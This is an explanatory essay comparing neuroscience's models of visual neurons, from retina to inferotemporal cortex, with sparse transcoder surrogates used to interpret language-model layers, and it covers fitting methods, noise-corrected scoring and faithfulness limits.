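# What neuroscience's models of visual neurons suggest about explaining the layers of language models

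## Fitting simple models to neurons and to language models

System identification means fitting a mathematical model that predicts a system's output from its input. Neuroscientists have applied it to the visual system since the 1960s. They show an animal images, record how a neuron responds, and look for a formula that predicts the response from the image. In the past few years, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI models, have started to do something similar with language models. They fit a simpler model to part of the network, check that its outputs are close to that part's outputs, and study the simpler model because the network itself is too hard to understand.

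Neuroscientists began fitting simple models long before interpretability researchers did. Their simple formulas predicted neurons near the eye well but neurons deeper in the brain badly. Language models pass text through dozens of layers before producing an answer, and perhaps the simple models that interpretability researchers fit will also predict the deeper layers badly.

### Predicting a neuron's response

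Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. A retinal ganglion cell, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, commonly fires 10 to 20 spikes per second at rest. It cannot fire far above 400 per second because it needs a millisecond or two to recover after each spike. An image can raise the rate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

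Wu, David and Gallant (2006), in *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification*, treat modeling a sensory neuron as a regression problem. Let *x* be a list of numbers describing the stimulus, such as the brightness of every pixel over the last fraction of a second, and let *y* be the response, such as a spike count. Given many recorded pairs, the task is to estimate a function *f* for which *f*(*x*) is close to *y*. Older experiments usually tested one hypothesis at a time, for instance that a cell prefers vertical bars to horizontal ones. A fitted function predicts the response to every possible image, including images nobody had a hypothesis about.

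A model with many parameters can fit the noise in its data, so researchers typically hold back about a tenth of the recordings and score the model only on those. The same image also rarely produces exactly the same spikes twice. No model can predict this variation, so a fair score considers only the explainable variance, the part of the variance that the stimulus drives.

In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) set a demanding standard for prediction. They say we know what the visual system does once we can predict how its neurons respond to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. Natural stimuli make this standard hard to meet. Experimenters favour bars, gratings and flickering noise, which are easy to control and analyse, and a model fitted to noise often predicts the response to more noise very well. But the model's predictions quickly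 get worse when the contrast of the noise changes, and in natural scenes contrast changes all the time.

The paper grew out of a symposium of people who build these models. For decades their field had one standard model, a weighted sum of the image, which was simple enough that everybody could agree on which findings should count as surprising. But they acknowledged that exceptions had accumulated at every stage and that, by 2005, the field had no agreed replacement.

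### From the retina to inferotemporal cortex

A neuron's receptive field is the part and pattern of the input that changes its response. For a typical ganglion cell, it is a small disc with a ring around it. Bright light on the disc raises the firing rate and bright light on the ring lowers it, or the other way round. A linear-nonlinear (LN) model describes this by giving each pixel a weight, positive in the disc and negative in the ring, or the reverse. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that keeps the predicted rate from dropping below zero. Real retinas are more varied, with perhaps 15 to 20 types of ganglion cell, some of which detect things like the direction of motion.

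Ganglion cells send their signals to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Neurons in its visual part, the lateral geniculate nucleus, have receptive fields much like those of the ganglion cells that feed them.

In primary visual cortex, or V1, the receptive fields of simple cells have elongated light-preferring and dark-preferring strips side by side, so these cells respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle. Complex cells also respond to a particular angle, but their response is the same for light and dark bars. A single weighted sum cannot do that, because swapping light for dark flips its sign. The usual model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two filters and adds them. A model with one filter and one curve is therefore too simple for roughly half of the cells in V1.

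V1 is followed by V2, V4 and inferotemporal cortex (IT), in that order. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* notes that V2 gets the vast majority of its feedforward cortical input from V1 and stops responding when experimenters silence V1. Some V2 neurons respond to crosses and angles. V4 neurons respond to curvature and to where a piece of outline sits on an object. IT neurons respond to whole complex shapes, including faces, largely regardless of the object's size or its place on the retina. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports finding no strongly face-selective cells in V2 and many in IT when macaques were shown 1,593 pictures of objects.

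Receptive fields also grow from V1 to IT. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives typical sizes of 0.1 to 1 degree of visual angle in V1, 1.4 degrees in V2, 4.8 in V4 and 5.8 to 12 in IT. (A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees.) *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information* gives a larger range for IT, 10 to 30 degrees, but nobody disputes that the fields get larger from V1 to IT.

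Wu and colleagues give three reasons why neurons later in the visual pathway are harder to model: they are more nonlinear, they represent more abstract properties of the stimulus, and attention, learning and memory alter their responses. The scores Carandini and colleagues collected fit that account. An LN model captured 81% of the variance in one ganglion cell's response to noise. In V1, the best conventional models predicted about 40% of the explainable variance under natural viewing conditions. In V4, the figure was about 10%.

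The decline in these numbers from the retina to V4 is probably real, but its steepness depends a good deal on which results one compares. The retinal figure comes from a single cell and an easy stimulus, so the test got harder as the neurons got deeper. The comparison between V1 and V4 is fairer because both used natural images and the same family of model, but the V4 result was unpublished and that model left out the timing of responses.

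### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text.

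Those vectors then go through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B-Base, a mid-sized open model, has 36. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens. For instance, if "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can shift the vector for "bat" towards the sporting sense and away from the animal. The MLP block processes each token's vector separately.

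Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, write a layer as follows, with a rescaling step left out:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vectors after layer $\ell$, written $h_\ell$, equal the original token vectors plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added up to that point. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

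The MLP deserves a closer look, because most of the surrogates discussed below stand in for it. In its classic form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ holds the weights of one artificial neuron. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve $\sigma$, which in the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ then determines what each active neuron adds to the residual stream.

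An artificial neuron in a classic MLP is, by construction, exactly a linear-nonlinear unit, the same form as the model of the ganglion cell, if we take its input to be the vector that arrives at its layer. (The match is looser for the gated MLPs in many newer models.) The neuron's response to the text need not have this form, because every earlier layer helps compute that vector.

### Why anyone would replace part of the network

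Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can record every neuron at once, get the same numbers each time they run the same input, and change any value to see what happens. Because there is no trial-to-trial noise, all of the variance is explainable. They also already have the exact formula, so looking for an approximate one is a little odd.

The exact formula does not explain much, because individual neurons in a language model often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Whatever the cause, this makes a list of neurons a poor explanation. The leading explanation for the mixed responses is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis and that neurons can end up with mixed meanings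 for other reasons.

One remedy is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to do the same job as part of the language model. The surrogate has far more units than the part it replaces, but it is sparse, meaning it is trained to use only a few of them on any given token. These units are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says the dominant approach to the problem is to fit such a surrogate and read it as a proxy for the model. The method's mathematics derives from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in the 1990s as an account of neurons in V1.

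The most relevant surrogates here are transcoders, which predict what an MLP adds to the residual stream from that MLP's input. A researcher can train one for each layer, but the same concept then tends to appear in several of them, because consecutive layers each add a little to it, and the resulting explanation is long and repetitive. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained one surrogate for the whole stack, called a cross-layer transcoder (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a single feature can cover work that the original network spreads over many layers.

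The results were useful, but far from reliable enough to use without checking. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When those features replaced all the MLPs, the resulting network picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, which made the test harder.

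### Does the pattern carry over?

Simple models of visual neurons were less accurate at later stages of the visual system. Shallow, sparse surrogates might similarly fail in the late layers of a language model.

Transcoders seem poorly suited to explaining late layers if those layers hold the products of long chains of computation. Each feature in a transcoder takes one weighted sum and applies one threshold, and models not much richer than that did badly in V4. A surrogate can add up many such features, but it still has only a single step of computation.

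The comparison could mislead in at least two ways, though. First, depth may not mean the same thing in the two systems. A model of a V4 neuron starts from the image, so it has to account for everything that the retina, the thalamus, V1 and V2 did. A transcoder for layer 30 starts from the residual stream at layer 30, which already contains the results of the earlier layers, so it has to account for only one MLP. The equivalent experiment in neuroscience would predict a V4 neuron from a complete recording of the neurons that feed it, which was far out of reach in 2005.

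The last layers of a language model also differ from IT because they have to produce a next token, and there is some evidence that this matters. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. At least in this model, the middle layers were the hardest to fit. When the researchers allowed the same number of active features at every layer, the surrogate missed over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer.

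Cross-layer transcoders differ because their early features also help predict MLP outputs many layers later. These predictions skip the intermediate stages, as a model of V4 does when it starts from pixels. If the neuroscience record applies anywhere, it probably applies to such long-range predictions.

The other problem is that a good fit may not reveal the mechanism. Carandini and colleagues wanted models that predict a neuron's responses, which is sensible because nobody has the neuron's formula. Even so, they begin their discussion of the retina by setting the circuitry aside and end by reversing that position, because knowing the circuitry could help in building a better model. For a language model, prediction alone is much less useful, since anyone who wants to know the network's output can run the network. The surrogate is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reaches the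 output by the same steps, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that theirs may not.

Lange and colleagues give a simple example of how this goes wrong in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They built a toy network by hand that solves a logic problem in two steps, one per layer, and trained a cross-layer transcoder on it. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it used only first-layer features, in effect looking up the answer, and its second-layer features never switched on. Researchers could see from the V4 models' low scores that something was missing, but they could not have seen from the transcoder's perfect score that it had lost half of the computation.

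## How a linear-nonlinear model is fitted and scored

Most attempts to model a visual neuron start with the linear-nonlinear (LN) model, and most of the more elaborate models exist to fix something it cannot do. As a formula, it is

$$r = f(w \cdot x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers describing the stimulus, *w* is the list of weights (the filter), and $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum. The curve *f* turns that sum into an expected firing rate *r*.

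The lists can be long because *x* has to hold several frames. *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) gives the example of a colour display with only 256 pixels. With three colours and a memory of 15 frames, *x* has 11,520 entries. The model reduces them all to a single number, $w \cdot x$, so it predicts the same rate for any two stimuli with the same $w \cdot x$, however different they look.

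### Recovering the filter and the curve

The classic way to find *w* is to show the animal white noise, a flickering checkerboard in which every square gets a new random brightness on every frame. The experimenter draws each brightness independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and measures it relative to the average grey, so dark squares have negative values. The next step is to average the stimuli that came just before spikes:

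$$a = \frac{\sum_t y_t\, x_t}{\sum_t y_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of spikes in time bin *t* and $x_t$ is the stimulus leading up to it. The result, *a*, is the spike-triggered average. If a cell fires more when a certain square gets brighter, that square will be bright in the average, while squares that don't affect the cell will average out to grey.

This average recovers the direction of *w* even when the neuron also has a nonlinear curve, and Chichilnisky gives a short proof. With Gaussian white noise, the probability of a stimulus *x* depends only on its length, not its direction. Reflecting any stimulus across the line along *w* gives a stimulus of the same length, which is therefore equally likely to appear. The reflection also has the same value of $w \cdot x$, so under the LN model it produces the same expected response. The two stimuli therefore get equal weight in the average,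 and when we add them, the parts perpendicular to *w* cancel and leave a vector along *w*. Every stimulus has such a partner, so the whole average points along *w*.

The length of *w* is undetermined, because doubling every weight and halving the sensitivity of *f* gives identical predictions. Experimenters can therefore set *w* equal to *a*.

To find *f*, researchers compute $w \cdot x$ for every time bin, group bins with similar values, and average the spike counts within each group. Plotting those averages against $w \cdot x$ traces the curve. Chichilnisky then fits a smooth S-shaped curve with three parameters for the maximum firing rate, the sensitivity to the filter's output, and the cell's drive without any stimulus.

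Fitting the model takes many spikes. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues report in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* that the error in the filter is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of spikes per stimulus dimension, so halving the error takes four times as many spikes. The rule of thumb they report from V1 experiments is at least 100 spikes per dimension.

### Why natural images bias the average

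The proof fails when some directions in the space of stimuli are more common than others. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Suppose a neuron responds only to pixel 1, so that *w* = (1, 0), but pixel 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with pixel 1. When pixel 1 is bright enough to cause a spike, pixel 2 is usually bright as well. The spike-triggered average is therefore proportional to (1, 0.9), as if the neuron weighted both pixels almost equally.

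If the stimuli are correlated but still Gaussian, the average is proportional to $Cw$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Multiplying the average by the inverse of $C$ recovers $w$ exactly, up to a scale factor.

Natural images are not Gaussian, though, and they contain edges and contours that this correction does not remove. The estimate can be wrong even when the stimuli are uncorrelated. Schwartz and colleagues simulated an LN neuron and showed it noise whose pixels were uncorrelated and equally likely to take any value within a fixed range. The average still pointed in the wrong direction, and more data would not have helped, because the estimate converges on the wrong answer.

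Fitting the wrong kind of model makes this problem worse. In *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*, Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) simulated auditory neurons with various nonlinearities and fitted linear models to their responses, using human speech as one of the stimuli. Even after correcting for correlations in the stimulus, the estimated receptive field could be larger than the true one.

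Beyond the early visual system, white noise is a poor substitute for natural stimuli. Wu and colleagues point out that neurons at later stages respond to structured patterns, which white noise almost never contains. Researchers therefore often stop using the average, assume a shape for *f*, and search for the *w* that makes the recorded spikes most probable. They usually add a penalty for large or jagged weights, because otherwise a filter with thousands of entries will fit noise in the recording. This method does not need a symmetric stimulus, but its result depends on assuming roughly the right shape for *f* and the right kind of variability.

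### A neuron whose average is zero

Some neurons defeat the spike-triggered average even under perfect Gaussian noise. The standard example is the usual model of a complex cell, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ standing for the outputs of its two filters:

$$r = x_1^2 + x_2^2$$

Flipping the sign of the whole stimulus leaves *r* unchanged, so each stimulus and its negative are equally likely to precede a spike. They cancel, and the average stimulus before a spike is zero. An experimenter who computed only this average might conclude that the neuron does not respond to the stimulus.

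The spikes do carry information about the stimulus, but it shows up in the spread of the stimuli and not in their mean. Suppose every input is Gaussian with variance 1. To get the variance of $x_1$ among the stimuli that precede spikes, we weight each stimulus by the response it produces:

$$\frac{E[x_1^2\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)]}{E[x_1^2 + x_2^2]} = \frac{3 + 1}{1 + 1} = 2$$

The 3 is the average fourth power of a Gaussian variable with variance 1. The same calculation gives 2 for $x_2$ and 1 for any input the neuron does not depend on. So the stimuli before spikes have twice the variance of the stimuli in general along two directions.

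Spike-triggered covariance finds such directions when they aren't known in advance. It computes the covariance matrix of the stimuli that preceded spikes and identifies the eigenvectors along which the variance is unusually high or low. Low variance marks patterns that suppress firing. Schwartz and colleagues tried the method on a simulated complex cell with a 48-dimensional stimulus and 4,298 spikes. The spike-triggered average had no structure, but two directions had clearly higher variance than the rest, and they spanned the same plane as the simulated cell's two filters.

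In real recordings the gap can be less clear, because a finite number of spikes makes some directions look unusual by chance. To address this, Schwartz and colleagues describe shifting the spike train by a random amount relative to the stimulus, which destroys any real relationship between the two, and repeating the analysis 1,000 times. Directions count as real only if they stand out from the results obtained with the shifted spike trains.

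Spike-triggered covariance has stricter requirements than the spike-triggered average, because it is only guaranteed to work with Gaussian stimuli. When Schwartz and colleagues applied it to a simulated neuron shown black-and-white noise, they recovered four suppressive filters, although the neuron had only two.

Even when the method works, it recovers only the plane spanned by the two filters, not the filters themselves. In the example above, replacing the two inputs with $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ gives exactly the same response to every stimulus, so no amount of input-output data can determine which pair the neuron uses. This is the mildest form of the faithfulness problem for language-model surrogates, and it arises even in a two-filter model with no errors.

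The curve must also still be estimated, and it now takes several inputs. With two filters, an experimenter can divide the plane of their outputs into squares and measure the firing rate in each. With four filters and 25 bins per filter, there are 390,625 boxes to measure. Pillow and Simoncelli (2006) call the estimation intractable beyond a few dimensions. Searching for the filters one at a time does not solve this problem with natural stimuli. Rowekamp and Sharpee (2011) found that such searches are then systematically biased (*Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli*).

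### Spike history and neighbouring neurons

A real neuron's spikes depend on its earlier spikes as well as on the stimulus, because it needs time to recover after each spike and sometimes fires in bursts. The models so far leave this out, which can also affect their filters. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall applied the standard methods to a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a very simple simulated cell that accumulates its input, gradually loses some of it, and spikes on reaching a threshold. The methods did not recover the computation even for this cell.

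The generalized linear model adds the missing influences to the weighted sum:

$$r_t = f\Big(w \cdot x_t + \sum_{\tau} h_\tau\, y_{t-\tau} + \sum_{j}\sum_{\tau} c_{j\tau}\, y^{(j)}_{t-\tau}\Big)$$

The weights $h_\tau$ apply to the neuron's own spikes $\tau$ time bins ago. A strongly negative weight at short delays makes a second spike unlikely while the cell recovers. The weights $c_{j\tau}$, called coupling terms, apply to the recent spikes of each neighbouring neuron *j*. For suitable choices of *f*, such as an exponential, the likelihood has a single peak, so a computer can find the best weights without getting stuck on worse ones.

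Coupling terms can improve a model's predictions without improving its description of the cell's receptive field. Meyer and colleagues warn that neighbouring neurons often respond to similar stimuli, so if the stimulus part of the model is wrong, the fit may use a neighbour's spikes to compensate. An experimenter who has shown the same stimulus many times can test for this by shuffling the trials so that each neuron's response comes from a different repetition. Any improvement in prediction that the neighbour's spikes still provide must then come from the shared stimulus.

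### Subunits, and why stacked LN stages are not an LN model

A generalized linear model still has only one filter for the stimulus. The subunit model has several, each with its own nonlinearity, and adds up their outputs before a final curve:

$$r = f\Big(\sum_{n} c_n\, g_n(k_n \cdot x)\Big)$$

Each $k_n$ is one subunit's filter, $g_n$ is its curve, and $c_n$ is the weight of its contribution. *Inferring Nonlinear Neuronal Computation Based on Physiologically Plausible Inputs* (McFarland, Cui and Butts, 2013) motivates this form with biology. A neuron's input comes from other neurons, which cannot fire at negative rates, so the signals it receives have already passed through a threshold.

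In one simulation, a retinal ganglion cell received two inputs, one responding when the light got brighter and the other when it got dimmer. The spike-triggered average looked like a mixture of the two inputs' filters and matched neither. Spike-triggered covariance found a plane containing both filters but did not identify the filters themselves. Fitting a subunit model may recover each filter, because assuming that each input has a threshold rules out many of the other pairs of filters that span the same plane.

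The fitting is harder because the likelihood can have several peaks. McFarland and colleagues alternately adjust the filters with the curves held fixed and the curves with the filters held fixed, and report that this works well in practice. In *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020) instead look for subunits by clustering the stimuli that preceded spikes. Researchers also commonly give many subunits the same filter at shifted positions in the image, which greatly reduces the number of weights.

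A classic transformer MLP computes each entry of its output using the subunit formula without the outer curve *f*. A transcoder has the same form, so in neuroscientists' terms, interpretability researchers are fitting subunit models with very many subunits, only a few of which are active at a time.

It may seem that a chain of LN stages should itself be an LN model. That is true if each stage has just one unit, because a curve applied to a curve is simply another curve. It stops being true once several units feed the next stage. Consider two subunits with thresholds at zero:

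$$r = \max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0)$$

In any LN model with two inputs, moving the stimulus at right angles to the filter *w* never changes the response. Here, *r* is 2 at (1, 1), and moving from there keeps *r* at 2 only if one input rises by as much as the other falls. But continuing in that direction to (3, −1) raises *r* to 3. No direction therefore leaves the response unchanged throughout, so no single filter can reproduce it. This is because of the thresholds. Without them, the response would be $x_1 + x_2$, which is an LN model with the filter (1, 1).

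Visual signals pass through several stages like this before they reach a neuron in visual cortex, which is a good reason to expect an LN model of that neuron to fail when the model's input is the image. Chichilnisky therefore expected the model to work best early in the visual pathway, but also noted that it describes some cortical cells surprisingly well. This may be because many nonlinear inputs, each covering a different range of contrasts, can add up to something nearly linear.

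### The cost of assuming less

All these models assume something about where the nonlinearity is. The Volterra expansion makes no such assumption. It approximates the response with a polynomial in the pixels:

$$r = k_0 + \sum_i k_i x_i + \sum_{i \le j} k_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \sum_{i \le j \le l} k_{ijl}\, x_i x_j x_l + \cdots$$

With enough terms, it can approximate any reasonable response function. The squaring unit from before needs only two nonzero coefficients, but the experimenter does not know which two and therefore has to estimate all of them.

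For an image with *d* pixels there are *d* linear coefficients, $d(d+1)/2$ quadratic ones, and $d(d+1)(d+2)/6$ cubic ones. For a single frame of 16 by 16 pixels, that is 256 linear, 32,896 quadratic, and 2,829,056 cubic coefficients. For ten frames, there would be about 3.3 million quadratic coefficients alone.

If each coefficient took 100 spikes to estimate and the neuron fired 20 times per second, the linear terms would take 21 minutes of recording, the quadratic terms 46 hours and the cubic terms 164 days. This is only a rough guide, because the rule of 100 spikes is for dimensions of the stimulus, not polynomial coefficients. Wu and colleagues say that recordings from a single neuron in a living animal usually last several hours at most, and that in practice people stop at the quadratic terms.

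Stopping at quadratic terms is also a strong assumption. A threshold or a response that levels off needs many polynomial terms, whereas Chichilnisky's version of the LN model handles both with three parameters. A neural network with one layer of ten hidden units would need 2,581 parameters for the same patch, by Wu and colleagues' formula. That is less than a tenth of the quadratic model's count, and the network can represent thresholds. But the quadratic model has a single best fit that is easy to compute, while fitting the network may give a poor solution.

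A shortage of data was a major reason neuroscientists kept their models simple. Interpretability researchers are much less limited by data, because they can run a language model on as much text as they can afford.

### Scoring a model against a noisy neuron

The fair score for a noisy neuron is the fraction of explainable variance explained:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error} - \text{noise variance}}{\text{total variance} - \text{noise variance}}$$

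Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 10, of which 6 is noise. The stimulus drives the other 4, so a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 6. A model with an error of 7 fails to explain 1 of the 4 units of variance driven by the stimulus, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The ordinary fraction of variance explained would be 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For a language model the noise variance is zero, so the score equals one minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the usual measure for surrogates.

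Experimenters estimate the noise by repeating a stimulus. Averaging *N* trials leaves the stimulus-driven part alone and divides the noise variance by *N*. With ten trials, the neuron in the example would have a variance of 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 in its averaged response. Meyer and colleagues give the formula that works backwards from the two measured variances:

$$\text{stimulus-driven variance} = \frac{N \times \text{variance of the average} - \text{average single-trial variance}}{N - 1}$$

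Here that is (10 × 4.6 − 10)/9 = 4, as it should be. "Noise" in this sense means anything in the response that does not repeat with the stimulus. If an animal's attention wanders between trials and changes the response, that change counts as noise, and leaving it out does not lower the model's score.

Papers report several different scores, and these can vary widely for the same model of the same neuron. The table compares them, assuming that the model's predictions have the right average and scale.

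| Target of the prediction | Fraction of variance explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single trials | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Average of ten trials | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Response without any noise | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The same model could have a correlation of 0.81 in one study and a raw score of 0.30 in another, so comparing the two numbers directly can be misleading. Squaring the correlation makes the scores easier to compare, but not if the predictions are off in scale. For example, a model that always predicts twice the true firing rate has a perfect correlation but a large squared error.

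Correcting for noise removes only some of these problems. Correlations still depend on the width of the time bins, and a model can follow slow changes in firing well while missing fast ones. Scores on easy and hard stimuli still aren't comparable. For very noisy neurons, the corrected score is unreliable because calculating it means dividing by a small, uncertain number. Meyer and colleagues suggest using a whole population of neurons. A model's score tends to be too high on the data used to fit it and too low on held-out data, so they plot both scores against each neuron's noise level and extrapolate to zero noise. The true average score for that kind of model should lie between the two results.

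The figures that Carandini and colleagues collected use different measures. The retinal figure is a share of the total variance, while the V1 and V4 figures are shares of the explainable variance. Correcting the retinal figure for noise could only raise it, so this mismatch cannot explain why the retina looks easier to predict than the cortex.

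## Models of the retina under noise and under natural scenes

The retina should be the easiest part of the visual system to model. Light affects a ganglion cell through a short chain of cells. Photoreceptors turn the light into electrical signals, bipolar cells relay those signals, and the ganglion cell adds up the input from its bipolar cells. Horizontal cells and amacrine cells also carry signals sideways. *Retinal Encoding Of Natural Scenes* (2022) calls this network one of the most intensely studied parts of the nervous system.

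The experiments are also unusually well controlled. Researchers can take a retina out of the eye, keep it alive for hours in an oxygenated solution, and lay it on a grid of electrodes that records many ganglion cells at once. A small screen projects the stimulus straight onto the photoreceptors, so the experimenters know what light each cell received. The isolated retina isn't affected by eye movements, lapses of attention or signals from the brain, so none of these can explain why a simple model fails.

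### Good predictions under white noise

Chichilnisky compared the LN model's predictions with predictions from the cell's own responses to earlier repeats of the same stimulus. One macaque ganglion cell received the same random flicker many times. The average of its first nine responses predicted the tenth with a typical error of 0.382 spikes per 15-millisecond bin. The LN model, fitted to a different flicker, had an error of 0.384. For a second cell, the model's error was 0.499, compared with 0.465 for the average of many repeats. Across 25 macaque cells and 12 salamander cells, the model's accuracy was generally close to that of repeated trials.

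This test was easier than it may sound because, in the example recording, the whole screen flickered in unison. The cell had no spatial pattern to respond to, so a model could have been wrong about how the cell combines light across space without losing accuracy. Chichilnisky also left open how well the model would describe responses to very different stimuli.

Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008), in *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, used a checkerboard whose squares flickered between two brightness levels at 120 frames per second. They recorded all 27 parasol cells in a small patch of macaque retina. Parasol cells are a common type of primate ganglion cell with a fairly large receptive field and fast responses. Eleven were ON cells, which respond to brightening, and 16 were OFF cells, which respond to darkening. They fitted a generalized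 linear model to seven minutes of responses and then tested it on new noise. For 26 of the 27 cells, the model captured 80–95% of the variance in the cell's average response.

Leaving out the coupling terms, which represent the influence of neighbouring cells, made almost no difference to that score. On single trials, though, the coupled model gave 8% more information about each spike. On nearly every trial, its predictions also matched the cell's spikes better than the cell's average response over all the repeats did. No model that uses only the stimulus can predict better than that average, so some of the variation that a noise-corrected score excludes was predictable from the neighbouring cells.

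### The same models under natural scenes

In 2016, another group tested a generalized linear model of macaque ON and OFF parasol cells with more natural stimuli. They showed photographs of natural environments and moved them to imitate the jumps and small drifts of an eye looking around. The model again predicted responses to white noise accurately, but when fitted to noise, it did not predict responses to the natural scenes. It still failed when the researchers fitted and tested it on natural scenes alone. Adding adjustable curves before and after the linear filter did not solve the problem.

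The failure after refitting is the more informative of the two. If the model had failed only when moved from noise to natural scenes, the cells might simply have needed different filters for the two stimuli. But no choice of filter worked well enough, which suggests that the problem was the single weighted sum itself. The high scores on noise had given little warning of this. (Researchers fit language-model surrogates to a particular collection of text, so the same worry applies to them on new inputs.)

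The size of the failure depends on the experiment. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, fitted LN models to 172 cells from two marmoset retinas, using responses to white noise and to a film with simulated eye movements. To test whether a receptive field measured with one stimulus works for the other, they kept the spatial filter from the first stimulus and refitted the rest of the model to the second. On the film, filters from noise gave correlations only 0.02 to 0.08 lower than filters fitted to the film itself. The drop was larger when filters from the film were used on noise, at 0.08 to 0.20.

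Vystrčilová and colleagues call the first of these gaps rather small and point out that it disagrees with the macaque result. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because their test let the temporal filter and the output curve adjust to the new stimulus. They also note that films contain large swings in brightness, which are easy to predict and make up much of the variance. A model can therefore score well on a film while mispredicting the cell's responses to finer structure. Still, their results are a good reason not to conclude that LN models fail on all natural stimuli.

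The fitted filters also changed. The opposing ring of the receptive field was stronger under the film than under noise in all four groups of cells. Midget cells, which have small receptive fields and are used for seeing fine detail, also had larger central discs under the film. Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the retina adapts to the kind of scene it receives. They argue that the difference cannot be fully explained by filters being estimated less precisely from the film, because the noise filters lacked the ring that ganglion cells are known to have.

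That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Meyer and colleagues' simulations of auditory neurons showed that an LN model missing a nonlinearity can have different best-fitting filters for different stimuli even if the cell doesn't change. A third stimulus, mixed into both the noise and the film, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the recordings did not include one.

The stronger ring fits the efficient coding hypothesis less well than it first seemed to. The hypothesis holds that neurons should avoid sending redundant information, and subtracting the surrounding light does remove some of the redundancy between neighbouring points in a natural scene. But when Vystrčilová and colleagues passed the film through the fitted filters, only those of ON parasol cells had a noticeable effect. They moved the film's spatial spectrum 10% of the way towards a flat, non-redundant one,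 while filters designed for the purpose moved it 88% of the way.

### Texture without a change in brightness

The LN model lacks rectification, a threshold at zero, before summation. In the standard account, each bipolar cell sums light over a small area and its signal is rectified on the way to the ganglion cell, so bipolar cells act as the subunits of the ganglion cell's receptive field.

Suppose an ON cell has two equally weighted subunits, and the light gets brighter by 1 unit on one and darker by 1 unit on the other. A linear receptive field adds 1 and −1 and gets 0, the same as for no change. With rectification, the −1 becomes 0 and the total is 1, so the cell responds. If the bright and dark halves then swap places, the total is 1 again. Experimenters test for rectifying subunits by showing a grating whose bright and dark bars keep swapping. A cell with such subunits responds to every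 swap, or twice per full cycle.

Freeman, Field and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution*, ran a version of this test on individual cones, the photoreceptors used in daylight. They darkened one cone and brightened another inside the receptive field of an OFF midget cell. If the cell simply added its inputs, the two changes should have roughly cancelled. In 73 of 78 pairs, the cell still gave at least half the response it gave to darkening one cone alone. On the standard account, the few pairs that did cancel fed the same bipolar cell, which added their signals before the rectifier.

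Some of the retina's nonlinearity arises before the rectification between bipolar and ganglion cells. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, recorded from horizontal cells, whose input reflects only the first stages of processing, in the outer retina. These cells responded to swapping gratings about half as strongly as ganglion cells did. They responded mainly because cones adapt quickly and respond more to strong darkening than to equally strong brightening.

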